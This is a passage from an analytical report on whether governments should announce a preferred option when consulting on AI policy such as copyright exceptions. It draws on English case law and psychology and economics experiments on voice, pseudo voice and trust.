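The European Union relies more on administrative standards than on judges. Its treaty obliges the European Commission to consult widely, and the Commission's own 2002 standards call for clear papers, enough time to reply and feedback to respondents, though the Commission chose not to make them legally binding. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals that it treated as urgent, including one to cut companies' sustainability duties,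 because it had not properly justified departing from its own rules on consultation and impact assessment. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot overturn a proposal. She objected to the steps the Commission had skipped, not to its having a preference.

### The case for stating a preference

Respondents need something concrete to answer. A composer can describe her worries if officials ask how copyright should treat AI, but if they ask about an opt-out that works through a website's settings, she can explain that she does not control the sites where her music appears. Officials could give her the same opportunity by working out several options in detail and favouring none, but they rarely have time. They tend to put the work into the option they like best, as they did in the British copyright paper.

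Stating a real preference is also candid, and English law sometimes expects it. Sheldon cites a 2006 case against Watford council in which the judge expected a body that was "minded" to take a particular course to tell consultees, so that they could focus their responses. But officials can say which way they lean without saying how strongly, because "minded to" can mean anything from a slight inclination to near-certainty. Respondents mostly want to know what would change the government's mind, and a statement of preference alone does not tell them.

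A stated preference lets critics attack the real plan. The head teachers' union could aim its objections at the five-point scale instead of dividing its effort among scales that nobody intended to adopt. But critics also need to know the reasons for the plan and the alternatives to it. Haringey's residents were shown the real plan, and hardly any of them mentioned another way to find the money.

### The case against

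Stating a preference probably lowers the influence that people expect their replies to have, which is one objection to doing so. But hiding the preference would not make the replies more influential. If officials already lean towards an option, a reply is equally likely to change the outcome whether or not they disclose this, and hiding it only keeps respondents from knowing their chances. The objection is a better argument against forming a preference too early than against disclosing one.

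The strongest objection is that the announcement itself may make officials less willing to move. A minister who has publicly named a favourite has to explain any reversal to colleagues, journalists and companies that have made plans around it. This lowers the actual chance of changing the outcome, as well as people's estimate of it. British ministers have twice backed away from a copyright exception, so a public position can be reversed, but both reversals followed pressure from a well-organised industry with supporters in Parliament. Nobody knows how many weaker groups have failed to get a reversal.

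A stated preference may also change who replies. Supporters may feel less need to respond, opponents may organise, and people with little at stake may give up. If the people who give up know things that nobody else has told officials, the consultation misses that information. A government can answer that a consultation is not an opinion poll, and that officials who weigh arguments lose nothing by reading more of them from one side, but this does not make up for the missing information.

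### When a reply is worth writing

A person is likely to give up on replying if *p* × *S* < *c*, where *p* is the chance that the reply changes the outcome, *S* is what the change would be worth to that person, and *c* is the cost of replying. Suppose a photographer stands to lose £1,000 from a new rule and values the time needed for a proper response at £50. Replying is worthwhile for her only if it has more than a 5% chance (50 / 1,000) of changing the outcome.

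Her chance of changing the outcome, *p*, is the chance that the government's mind is open multiplied by the chance that, if it is, her reply would tip the decision. The figures below are invented.

| What the government publishes | Chance that its mind is open | Chance that her reply tips an open mind | Chance that her reply changes the outcome | Expected gain from replying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
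| Several options, none favoured | 80% | 5% | 4% | £40 |
| A preferred option without reasons | 60% | 5% | 3% | £30 |
| A preferred option, with reasons and the evidence that would change it | 60% | 15% | 9% | £90 |

She replies only in the third case. Learning of the preference makes her more suspicious, but she can see from the published reasons which evidence to send, and this outweighs the added suspicion. If her suspicion rises as much as it does here, replying is worth £50 only if her reply has more than about an 8.3% chance of changing an open mind.

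Announcing a preference can also discourage people from responding. Suppose a colleague's reply would have a 7% chance of changing the outcome if the government were open-minded. After reading a neutral consultation paper, he puts the chance at 5.6%, because the government may have already decided, and he still replies. If the paper states a preference without reasons, his estimate drops to 4.2% and he does not reply.

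People with large stakes are much harder to discourage. A developer with £1 million at stake and a £5,000 bill for lawyers has a threshold of 0.5%, and would reply in every row of the table. A preference published without reasons would therefore tend to discourage people with small stakes first. Campaigners can bring them back by making it quicker to reply. A template letter that takes £2 worth of time lowers the photographer's threshold to 0.2%, though officials learn little from many copies of the same letter.

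The calculation leaves out other reasons people respond, such as anger, duty or a friend's request. The UK's 2024 copyright consultation, which named a preferred option, drew about 130 times as many responses as the 2021 one, which did not. Generative AI became far better known between the two, so the announcement cannot explain the whole increase, but it clearly did not deter people from responding.

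### Lawful and still distrusted

The table applies the English rules to the five degrees of signalling.

| Degree of signalling | Usual legal position | What would make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| No option named | Lawful, and the Gunning requirements may not apply | Treating it as the full consultation that ministers had promised, as in the nuclear case |
| Several options, none favoured | Lawful | A decision already taken in private |
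| Tentative preferred option, with reasons | Lawful, as in the Gateshead, Brent and Ofsted cases | Misleading people about the alternatives, as in Haringey |
| Decision in principle | Lawful if the decision-maker would still reconsider, or if the consultation openly covers only the details | A duty or promise to consult on the main question, which is in fact closed |
| Decision already taken | Lawful as an announcement | Inviting views on whether to do it |

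Stakeholders and judges are most likely to disagree about the fourth row. Sheldon writes that a body may consult even on a decision in principle, as long as its mind is "genuinely ajar". Suppose a minister would abandon a plan only for some extraordinary new argument, and the photographer puts her chance of supplying one at 1 in 500. The consultation can still be lawful, but she would be right to ignore it, because replying costs her £50 and is only worthwhile if her chance is at least 1 in 20.

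Respondents can also lose trust in a consultation on evidence that would not persuade a judge. A claimant has to produce evidence of a closed mind and show that something went badly wrong. A stakeholder deciding whether to trust a ministry has no such burden of proof, and can take account of a remark in a meeting, a minister's friendships or how the last consultation turned out. In the NAHT case, the judge discounted what the union's leader recalled from meetings with Ofsted, but the union's members had no reason to do so.

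Lord Wilson said that one purpose of fair consultation is to avoid the "sense of injustice" that people affected by a decision would otherwise feel. A court ruling in favour of the consulting body does not guarantee that they won't feel it. Whittaker's *NAHT loses appeal against Ofsted judicial review refusal* reported that the NAHT lost its appeal later in November 2025. Ofsted welcomed what it called confirmation that its consultation had been fair and hoped the union would drop its talk of further action, but the union's general secretary said it would explore all its options, including a strike or other industrial action. The judge's earlier remarks in the High Court's *National Association of Head Teachers v Ofsted Outline reasons* (2025) may explain this response. He suggested that the claim "wears the clothes of a procedural challenge" while the union's real complaint was about grading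 itself.

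## What experiments show about being heard before and after a decision

The judge in the Ofsted case asked whether the consultation was lawful, not whether head teachers felt they had been heard fairly. Psychologists have studied that feeling since the 1970s, usually by letting some people speak before a decision, giving others no say, and comparing their reactions to the same result. Their experiments are the best available evidence on whether announcing a preferred outcome early lowers trust, although few involve a government and none involves AI.

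### Two reasons to want a say

The research began when John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, compared two courtroom procedures for settling disputes. In an adversarial procedure, each side chooses a representative who gathers and presents its evidence, and a third party decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, the third party also investigates. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990), a thesis that reviews this work, reports that people rated the result as fairer after the adversarial procedure, even when the result was the same.

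Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing decision control, which is power over the result, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. In a 1974 experiment with five procedures, people liked the adversarial one most and bargaining without a third party least, even though bargaining would have left them all the decision control. They were apparently willing to let someone else decide as long as they could make their case. A consultation also lets people make their case while someone else decides, but it gives them less process control because officials choose the questions and the options.

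On the instrumental account of voice, people value being heard because it may get them a better result. A songwriter, for example, answers a copyright consultation hoping that officials will change the rule.

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that voice also has symbolic value, because someone in authority who asks for a person's opinion and listens to it shows that the person counts. A songwriter consulted on an AI rule might feel better treated for having been asked, even if the rule stays the same.

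The theories make different predictions about a decision that nobody can change. If voice is purely instrumental, asking people for their views is pointless and may annoy them. If voice is partly symbolic, asking should still do some good if the decision-maker seems to listen. Menke found support for both theories in his experiment, in which 104 students reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They rated the procedure as fairer when the employee's comments had more influence and when the appraiser treated the employee more considerately.

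### The goal-setting experiment

The best-known attempt to separate the two reasons is *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990). They gave 179 students a task with a work goal. Every student ended up with a goal of 10, but the researchers varied how the experimenter arrived at it.

| Group | What the experimenter did | Fairness rating, out of 5 |
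|---|---|---|
| No voice | Set the goal at 10 without asking | 2.43 |
| Voice after the decision | Set the goal at 10, then asked for the student's opinion | 3.15 |
| Voice before the decision | Suggested a goal of 12, asked for the student's opinion, then set the goal at 10 | 3.70 |

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure 1.27 points higher than those who did not speak. Students who spoke after the decision, too late to affect it, still rated the procedure 0.72 points higher, more than half of that gain. This is hard to explain if people want a say only to get a better result.

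The researchers also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of voice's effect on perceived fairness came from the students' sense of control. If voice worked only by making students feel in control, those who felt equally in control should have given similar fairness ratings whether or not they had spoken. Control explained part of the effect but not all of it. This evidence is weaker than the ratings themselves, because a questionnaire measures a sense of control imprecisely, and any part of it that the questions missed would look like a symbolic effect.

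The experimenter told the students who spoke before the decision which goal he had in mind, heard their views and then changed the goal. Students rated this procedure, in which the decision-maker stated a preference before hearing them, as the fairest.

This doesn't prove that stating the preference helped. Everyone who spoke before the decision had first heard a preferred number, so the rating of 3.70 combines the effects of speaking early, hearing the experimenter's preference and seeing him give way. He also moved in the direction most students would have wanted. A goal of 10 probably seemed generous to students who had just heard 12, and the other two groups had no such comparison.

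The concession was also scripted. The experimenter would have lowered the goal to 10 whatever the students said, so strictly speaking this was pseudo voice, in which a decision-maker invites people to speak but does not consider what they say. Because the students did not know this, their ratings show how people respond to the appearance of influence. A government could in theory create the same appearance by announcing a harsher rule than it wants and then softening it.

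### When asking does harm

The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues gave the name "fair process effect" to people's tendency to accept a result more readily after a fair procedure. In the same line of research, they also found the opposite, which psychologists call the frustration effect. People who had a say and still received a poor result could end up more dissatisfied than people who had no say, because being asked had raised their hopes. This was particularly so if they learned that a peer also considered the result unfair.

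Peers matter in consultations because respondents rarely form their opinions alone. Thousands of people answered the British copyright consultation with template letters, so they knew that many others shared their objections. If the government had gone ahead with the opt-out exception, these respondents would have been in much the same position as Folger's frustrated participants.

In an experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, one person divided $20 with another, always keeping $17 and handing over $3. Some recipients could first say something to the divider. Those who had spoken thought the divider less fair and were less satisfied than those who had not. The researchers concluded that having a voice in such a situation is "not just neutral, it is deleterious".

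*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) later tested the same idea on government decisions, in a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. A minipublic is a group of randomly selected citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and advise the government. Participants read an invented newspaper article about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, a minipublic of 50 citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a minipublic.

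The table shows how ratings differed from those of participants who read that the government had only discussed the matter internally. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Government adopted both recommendations | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
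| Trust in the government generally | No clear change | −0.24 |

Ignoring a minipublic's advice lowered perceived fairness about as much as following the advice raised it. On those figures, a government that wants to look fair should convene a minipublic only if it is at least 50% likely to follow the advice. The threshold is about 54% for acceptance of the decision and about 57% for trust on transport.

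A government that adopted one of the two recommendations scored 0.15 to 0.32 points lower on perceived fairness than one that had not convened a minipublic, although Van Dijk and Lefevere call this part of their analysis exploratory. They also cite an OECD count of 55 real minipublics, in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. If those proportions and the effects from the Flemish experiment held elsewhere, convening a minipublic would raise perceived fairness by an average of 0.03 to 0.12 points, which is close to zero.

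*Scaling up* (Germann et al., 2022), a study of 1,309 participants in Ireland, found that minipublics made decisions seem more legitimate, but mostly when the authorities followed the recommendations. The effect was mainly among people with low political trust. This is encouraging for a government consulting people who already distrust it, as long as it is prepared to act on what they say.

Neither experiment involved a preferred option announced in advance. The Flemish government in the article disclosed what it wanted only when it rejected the citizens' advice, and its standing still suffered. A ministry that hides its preference during a consultation and then does what it always intended can therefore expect resentment too, but later.

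### Pseudo voice

Asking for people's views with no intention of considering them (pseudo voice) should do the most harm, if people notice it. In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation, those with more opportunity to speak reported speaking up more, but this link was weaker among employees who felt that their managers ignored them. Employees who spoke up less reported more conflict with colleagues.

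The researchers called this evidence that voice can backfire, which seems too strong. They measured everything in one survey, so conflict might have made people go quiet, rather than silence causing conflict. Few employees felt badly ignored, and the average score for disregard was 2.08 on a seven-point scale. The benefit of having a say faded among those who felt more ignored than average, but the survey does not establish that they were worse off than colleagues who had no say.

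Fourteen of the organisation's managers rated their own disregard for staff input at 2.50, slightly higher than the employees rated it. The group is small, but the result suggests that pseudo voice often goes undetected, and while it does, a manager can benefit from the goodwill that asking creates. The researchers expected this goodwill to fade as employees noticed that nothing came of their suggestions. A government is less likely to hide its disregard for long, because journalists, opposition politicians and leaked documents can expose it.

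ter Mors and van Leeuwen (2023), in *It matters to be heard*, tested pseudo voice directly. They asked 395 people in the Netherlands to imagine living in a town where a developer planned to capture carbon dioxide and then use or store it. Another 240 people in the UK imagined a planned wind farm. Participants read one of three accounts. Residents could give their opinion and the developer considered it, or they could give it and the developer did not consider it, or they had no opportunity to give it.

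Genuine voice made people more willing to accept the project because they thought the process was fairer and trusted the developer more. Pseudo voice could be as bad as no voice at all. In a summary published by Universiteit Leiden (2023), ter Mors linked this to a common complaint from communities that decision-makers settle a project's design before consulting anyone.

Participants in all three groups knew what the developer wanted to build, and genuine voice still raised acceptance. But they were also told whether the developer had considered residents' views, which people who answer a real consultation have to judge for themselves. A stated preference probably matters most as evidence for that judgment.

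The closest experiment to a consultation on a preferred option comes from economics. In *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011) paired 186 students, with one in each pair acting as a "principal" (the manager) and the other as an "agent" (the worker). The agent received 12 points, worth $1.50 each, and could transfer some to the principal, who got two points for every point transferred. Five possible rules determined how much a transfer would cost the agent.

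1. Principal and agent each privately picked the rule they preferred.
2. The principal could pay a small fee to find out which rule the agent had picked.
3. The principal decided whether to apply the agent's rule or keep to their own.
4. The agent learned the decision and chose how much to transfer.

A generous transfer was a gift, so its size is a measure of goodwill that cost the agent real money.

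| What the principal did | Number of pairs | Average transfer | Agents who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the agent and followed the agent's choice | 21 | $4.57 | 0% |
| Did not consult | 49 | $3.37 | 31% |
| Consulted the agent and ignored the agent's choice | 23 | $2.48 | 48% |

The gap between the second and third rows is less certain than it looks. The difference in average transfers was only marginally significant, and the difference in the share who gave nothing could easily be due to chance. The principals also chose whether to consult and whether to follow, so agents were not ignored at random. Principals more often accepted a rule close to their own, and nearly half of them wanted the rule that suited medium-sized transfers. Agents who also wanted that rule tended to be more generous to begin with. Among agents who were not consulted, they gave $5.55 on average, compared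 with $2.48 for those who preferred the rule that made small transfers cheap. Some of the apparent punishment for being ignored may therefore come from stingier agents being ignored more often. Corgnet and Hernán-González recorded the initial choices partly to control for such differences.

In the experiment, slightly more than half of the principals, the people doing the consulting, ignored the agent's choice after paying to learn it. Most of them said their own rule was better, and one wrote, "His rule wasn't as good as mine." In the two sessions where the researchers asked about expectations, principals who ignored the agent's choice expected to earn about 10% less than if they had followed it. They were reluctant to change course even though they had chosen in private, with no prior announcement and no colleagues or journalists to face. A public announcement may make officials more reluctant.

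### Why the results differ

In a 1990 experiment, students rated a conversation that could not affect the decision more highly than no conversation at all. Participants in later experiments resented being consulted when it made no difference. Several differences between the experiments probably explain the conflicting results, though no single experiment varied them all.

In the 1990 experiment, students who spoke after the decision had no reason to expect a change, because the experimenter openly set the goal before asking for their opinion. The developer in the Dutch and British scenarios, by contrast, invited opinions as if they mattered and then disregarded them. *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies's survey of 102 working people, found that they judged a procedure as fairer if they had a say and if the decision-maker justified the decision and seemed sincere. A government that has made a decision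 in principle can still be sincere by saying so and asking only about what remains open. The British copyright paper fell short of this because it left readers unsure whether the main question was still open.

Disregard was also much more visible in the later experiments. The students who spoke after the decision saw that the goal stayed at 10, but nobody told them that the experimenter had taken no notice. Participants in the pseudo voice scenarios read exactly that, and the Flemish participants read a list of recommendations followed by the different measures the government had adopted. Real consultations are usually somewhere in between. Respondents can compare the outcome with what they asked for, but only a detailed government response can show them whether anyone considered their arguments.

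The groups also differed in whether they could have been disappointed before. The 1990 students met the experimenter once, for a modest task, and had no history with him. The healthcare employees had worked for their organisation for 11 years on average, and people who have been ignored before are more likely to expect it again. British creators were closer to the employees, because an earlier government had already consulted them and chosen the option they liked least before they answered the 2024 consultation.

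The decision-maker's own interests probably matter too. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers* (2017) reported that people who could state their opinion before a decision were kinder to the decision-maker afterwards, whatever the decision was. That decision-maker was impartial, whereas the person dividing the $20 kept $17 of it. Ministers gain no money personally from a copyright rule, but they want investment from AI developers. The more a stakeholder believes that this wish for investment will decide the rule, the more a consultation will resemble the $20 game.

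### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that varied only whether a government stated its preference before consulting. The existing experiments either vary something else at the same time or don't reveal the preference until the end.

| Experiment | What people knew about the decision-maker's preference before they spoke | How the decision-maker responded | Effect compared with having no say |
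|---|---|---|---|
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley, voice before | A tentative goal of 12 | Lowered it to 10 | Much fairer |
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley, voice after | A final goal of 10 | Kept it | Fairer |
| ter Mors and van Leeuwen, genuine voice | The developer's planned project | Considered residents' views | More acceptance and trust |
| ter Mors and van Leeuwen, pseudo voice | The developer's planned project | Did not consider them | No better |
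| Corgnet and Hernán-González | Nothing | Followed or ignored the agent | More goodwill if followed, probably less if ignored |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere | Nothing | Adopted or rejected the advice | Fairer if adopted, less fair if rejected |

A fairly simple experiment could test how announcing a preferred outcome affects trust. Participants would read the same consultation paper on, say, independent testing of AI models, except that half of the copies would add that the government leaned towards a public testing institute. The researchers would ask how much participants trusted the government and how likely they thought it was that replies could change the outcome. They would then tell both groups the same final decision and ask again. In some versions of the experiment the government would choose the institute, and in others it would choose something else.

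The second round of questions is essential because the effect could reverse. Stating a preference probably lowers trust at first by making people doubt that their replies will matter. If the government then changes its position, people who heard the preference can see the change, as the 1990 students did. People who never heard it can't tell whether the government changed its mind or had already made that decision. If the government keeps its position, the stated preference may make the consultation look like a sham.

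The existing results suggest that people would rate a government highest if it stated a preference and then changed it, and lowest if it stated a preference and kept it despite strong opposition. A government that never stated a preference would probably fall between them. This ordering is a guess, and a government could not honestly use it to improve its ratings, because it should change its mind only when it finds good reasons to.

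The experiment should also vary whether the government gives its reasons, since Bies's survey suggests that a justification matters in itself.

### From students to organised interests

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public with little at stake, so the findings apply unevenly to people who answer AI consultations, such as publishers' lawyers, developers' policy teams and union officials.

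Professionals probably care less about the symbolic value of being heard. A developer's policy officer replies because it is her job, and she judges a consultation mainly by whether it changes the rule. A stated preference may also surprise her less, because she is likely to know more about how governments work and may have guessed it months earlier from meetings with officials.

The symbolic side matters more for the people whom organisations represent. Most musicians did not meet an official during the copyright consultation and heard about it from a union, a campaign or the news. The Flemish experiment resembles their position fairly well, since its participants read a newspaper article about a process that other people had taken part in. It found that people who had not taken part also reacted to the process. But its participants came from a volunteer panel in which men, older people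 and graduates were over-represented, and the decision they read about was a fictional one on transport spending.

In three experiments by Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010), students trusted a decision-maker more when different interest groups had equal opportunities to state their opinions on carbon storage, and this trust made them more willing to accept the decision. These results suggest that a minister who lawfully consults only one side on a policy may still lose some trust.

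Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, surveyed people in Belgium about environmental rules. Consultation made the procedure more acceptable, especially if regulators gave access to different types of stakeholders, but it had no direct effect on whether people accepted the resulting rule. This suggests that consulting on an unpopular AI rule may not make it popular.

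Those two teams asked individuals how they felt about groups, but the groups themselves may react differently depending on what a rule does to them. In *A Double-Edged Sword?*, a conference paper on Belgian regulation, van Heerebeek and Bursens expect firms to welcome close collaboration with regulators because it gives them influence and makes rules more practical. They expect groups that speak for the public or for a rule's beneficiaries to see the same collaboration as cosy and to trust the regulator less. If so, a single average effect of announcing a preference would be misleading, since the same announcement could reassure an AI developer and alarm a musicians' union.

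The size of the effects also calls for caution. In Flanders, a single ignored minipublic lowered ratings of the process by 0.64 points but general trust in the government by only 0.24. People can think a consultation was badly run without changing their overall opinion of the government. Van Dijk and Lefevere measured these reactions within minutes of presenting an invented event, so they could not tell whether the loss of trust would fade in a month or build up over several real consultations.

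Questionnaires also measure behavior only indirectly. The agents in the $1.50-a-point game lost money by reacting as they did, but a few dollars at most, and they faced no inspections. A field experiment with Vietnamese firms is more useful than any of these studies for judging whether being consulted changes how a business behaves.

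## Distrust of the process versus dislike of the proposal

A songwriter who reads that ministers prefer an opt-out copyright exception may trust them less because they seem to have made up their minds before hearing from her. Or she may trust them less only because she dislikes the exception, in which case announcing the preference early did not itself reduce her trust.

Asking her whether she distrusts the process or dislikes the proposal won't help much, because people who dislike a decision tend to call the process unfair too. Comparing her with someone who wanted the exception is more useful.

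### A two-by-two test

Suppose the government favours the opt-out exception, which developers want and creators do not. (In reality, developers were divided, and some wanted a looser rule.) Ministers either state this preference in the consultation paper or keep it to themselves. The table shows what each explanation predicts will happen to trust in the government while the consultation is open.

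| Case | If people distrust the process | If people dislike the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, preference kept back | No change | No change |
| Creators, preference stated | Trust falls | Trust falls |
| Developers, preference kept back | No change | No change |
| Developers, preference stated | Trust falls, because their replies seem to count for less too | Trust rises, because they expect to get what they want |

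Distrust of the process and dislike of the proposal would produce the same reaction in creators, the obvious group to study. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by looking at how developers react to a stated preference.

Both effects could operate at once. Suppose that stating the preference costs the government *p* points of trust with everyone, because of the process. It also gains *o* points with people who like the proposal and loses *o* points with people who don't. Trust then changes by *C* = −*p* − *o* among creators and by *D* = −*p* + *o* among developers, so a researcher who measured both changes could work out each effect:

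*p* = −(*C* + *D*) / 2 and *o* = (*D* − *C*) / 2

If trust fell by 1.2 points among creators and rose by 0.4 among developers (invented figures), *p* would be 0.4 and *o* would be 0.8. The process would explain a third of the creators' loss of trust, and dislike of the proposal would explain the rest.

This calculation assumes that the process bothers both groups equally, which is probably wrong.

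### Why losers mind the process more

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 samples of people who had faced decisions such as pay freezes, layoffs and arbitration rulings. They compared the effects of procedural justice (how fair people thought the process was) and outcome favourability (how far the decision gave people what they wanted). A fair process mattered most to people who had done badly, and people reacted worst when a bad result came from an unfair process.

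In a 1993 experiment, Jerald Greenberg had participants do a clerical task and paid some of them less than their work deserved. He also varied whether he used a valid method to measure their performance and how considerately he treated them. Participants stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not pool these effect sizes, because the studies measured reactions as different as theft and loyalty to an employer. Their main table also lists only studies that found a significant combined effect. The review therefore shows that the pattern recurs in many settings, but not how strong it is or how often researchers failed to find it.

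If the pattern holds for consultations, it changes the result of the two-by-two test. Suppose the process lowers trust in the government by 0.7 points among creators but only 0.1 among developers, while the proposal itself lowers creators' trust by 0.5 points and raises developers' trust by the same amount. Trust still falls by 1.2 points among creators and rises by 0.4 among developers, as before, but the process now accounts for 58% of the creators' loss (0.7 / 1.2) instead of a third. So if developers don't complain about a stated preference, that is weak evidence that the process was fair. They may have noticed the same fault and not minded because it favoured them.

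### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Brockner and Wiesenfeld drew mainly on studies of decisions by employers and courts about individuals. Policy decisions affect many people at once, and experiments on them have found that the process matters much less.

The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with secondary-school students. In 18 of them, participants said what they wanted on an issue, such as banning religious symbols in schools, and then read what had been decided and who had decided it. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 per class on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how each class reached its decision. Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

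In all 27 experiments, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance more than a better procedure did. The table gives four examples, including a later check on a random sample of Swedish adults. Effects are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.40 equals about 2.4 points on the original seven-point scale.

| Participants | Difference in procedure | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
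|---|---|---|---|
| 312 adults, recruited at a railway station | A referendum instead of expert officials | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1,001 randomly selected adults | A referendum instead of local politicians | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 118 students | A discussion before an expert decided, instead of none | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 210 students | Neutral organisers, instead of ones who helped the losing side by forcing a second vote | 0.14 | 0.25 |

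The third experiment is the closest to a consultation. Letting students have their say barely changed whether they accepted the result, but it raised perceived fairness by 0.17. Getting the result they wanted raised perceived fairness by 0.30.

The fourth experiment is closest to a government that signals a preference, because the organisers openly wanted one side to win. Twelve of the 27 experiments varied how the decision-makers ran a given procedure, and this was the only one in which the difference clearly affected acceptance. Forcing a second vote is much cruder than stating a preferred option with reasons, so a consultation paper would probably do less harm than this result implies. Still, the result suggests that people forgive a dull or limited procedure more easily than a biased one.

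In the railway station experiment, people who disliked the result rated the process as less fair. Using a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.29, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.20, although the outcome was not evidence of how fair the referendum or the officials had been. A musician who calls a consultation a sham may be right, but some of her certainty probably comes from opposing the policy.

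In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and colleagues found that politicians gained more by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But people who didn't get the policy they wanted rarely accepted that politicians had listened. If British ministers had gone ahead with the opt-out exception, their promise that a person would read every response would probably have convinced few of the exception's opponents that they had been heard.

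These experiments measured acceptance of a single decision, not trust in the people who made it. Earlier research cited by Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the result is fair, while opinions of the institution depend more on whether the process is fair. Esaiasson and colleagues likewise thought fair procedures might build long-term trust even if they could not make an unpopular policy acceptable. If this holds, a publisher's view of the opt-out exception would depend mostly on its contents, while her willingness to believe the department next time would depend more on how it had behaved.

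### Trust before anyone knows the outcome

Researchers can remove the effect of the outcome by measuring trust before people learn the decision. The Dutch experiments on carbon capture and storage did this, and found that people trust a decision-maker more after it gives interest groups an equal hearing. *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) describes their designs in detail. In every experiment, students at Leiden University read that a board was advising the Dutch government on whether to store carbon dioxide underground.

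- **Voice or none (40 students).** Some read that the board had invited views from both environmental groups and industry, and others that it had invited neither. Average trust in the board was 4.71 out of 7 with voice and 3.82 without. The students then learned what the board had recommended. Those who had read about voice accepted the advice more readily, by 5.62 to 4.61, whether it was for or against storage.
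- **Equal or unequal voice (80 students).** Trust was 4.55 when the board heard both sides, 3.72 when it heard only environmental groups and 3.52 when it heard only industry. Earlier research had found that the Dutch public trusted environmental groups more than industry on this subject, but hearing only the more trusted side did not help the board.
- **Informed or uninformed (83 students).** Half read about carbon storage beforehand, and the other half read an unrelated text about the Dutch climate. Among informed students, trust was 5.26 if the board consulted a sample of the public and 4.18 if it did not. Among uninformed students, the figures were 5.10 and 4.98, nearly the same.

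In the first two experiments, students rated the board before they knew what it would recommend, so they could not have been reacting to an outcome they disliked. This is good evidence that a process alone can lower trust. In a statistical analysis, trust also appeared to explain part of the effect on acceptance.

The third experiment matters for AI consultations because the people who respond tend to be well informed. A composer who has spent months reading about training data is more likely to notice whom ministers have listened to than someone who knows little about the issue.

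Announcing a preferred option can suggest that some groups had more say than others, even if they didn't. If ministers announce the option developers asked for, creators may infer that ministers heard the developers' arguments in private first.

The samples were small, and the students had no strong feelings about carbon storage. Their initial attitudes to it did not affect the results. Terwel warned that people's own preferences might matter more on issues they cared about, such as copyright for musicians. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible, because the process can affect trust a good deal when people have little stake in the outcome, while the outcome usually matters more when they have a preference.

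### Doubts about competence and doubts about integrity

Two more of Terwel's experiments, with 73 and 75 students, are relevant to how people respond when a distrusted organisation states its preference. The students read about an unnamed organisation that either supported or opposed carbon storage. Terwel described it as knowledgeable or not in one experiment, and as honest or dishonest in the other. The table shows how much the students then accepted carbon storage themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7.

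| Description of the organisation | Organisation supports storage | Organisation opposes storage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 4.71 | 3.28 |
| Not knowledgeable | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| Honest | 4.78 | 4.11 |
| Dishonest | 3.59 | 4.72 |

Students followed the position of a knowledgeable organisation and ignored that of an ignorant one. The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance. But when the organisation was dishonest, students liked carbon storage less if the organisation supported it than if the organisation opposed it. Terwel attributed this to a known tendency for people to infer more about someone's honesty from one dishonest act than about someone's ability from one mistake.

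This means that if stakeholders think ministers are merely incompetent, a stated preference should not change what they think of the option. If they think ministers are dishonest, a stated preference may turn them against the option. Distrust of the process can therefore cause dislike of the proposal, as well as the other way round. However, the organisation in the experiment was only one interested party, and the students were told outright that it was dishonest. People who answer consultations have to judge ministers' honesty from much weaker evidence.

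Signalling a preference probably makes people doubt a minister's integrity more than their competence. If a minister invites views on every option but seems to have already chosen one, people have a reason to think the invitation is insincere. The minister can avoid that mismatch by openly admitting to leaning one way.

Doubts about ministers' competence come from what they prefer. The opt-out exception depended on immature tools, so a photographer could conclude that ministers did not understand her business without also suspecting that they had decided in secret.

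### What the public expects of consultations

Most people have low expectations of consultations. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that 32% of people in the latest survey of 33 member countries, mostly carried out between September and November 2025, thought it likely that their government would adopt the views expressed in a consultation. The figure was the same in the 2023 survey, according to the OECD's *Governments must better engage all citizens to tackle growing gaps in trust* (2024). Some doubters may have reasoned that no government could adopt all the views expressed, because respondents disagree. Still, only 39% thought that taking part in a consultation had a moderate or significant influence on government, compared with 68% for voting. Only 8% had taken part in a consultation in the previous year.

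The same survey included questions related to competence and integrity. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that 42% expected their government to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, but only 32% expected it to refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society. People who think that governments give in to companies will readily take a government's preference for an industry's favoured option as proof that it has done so.

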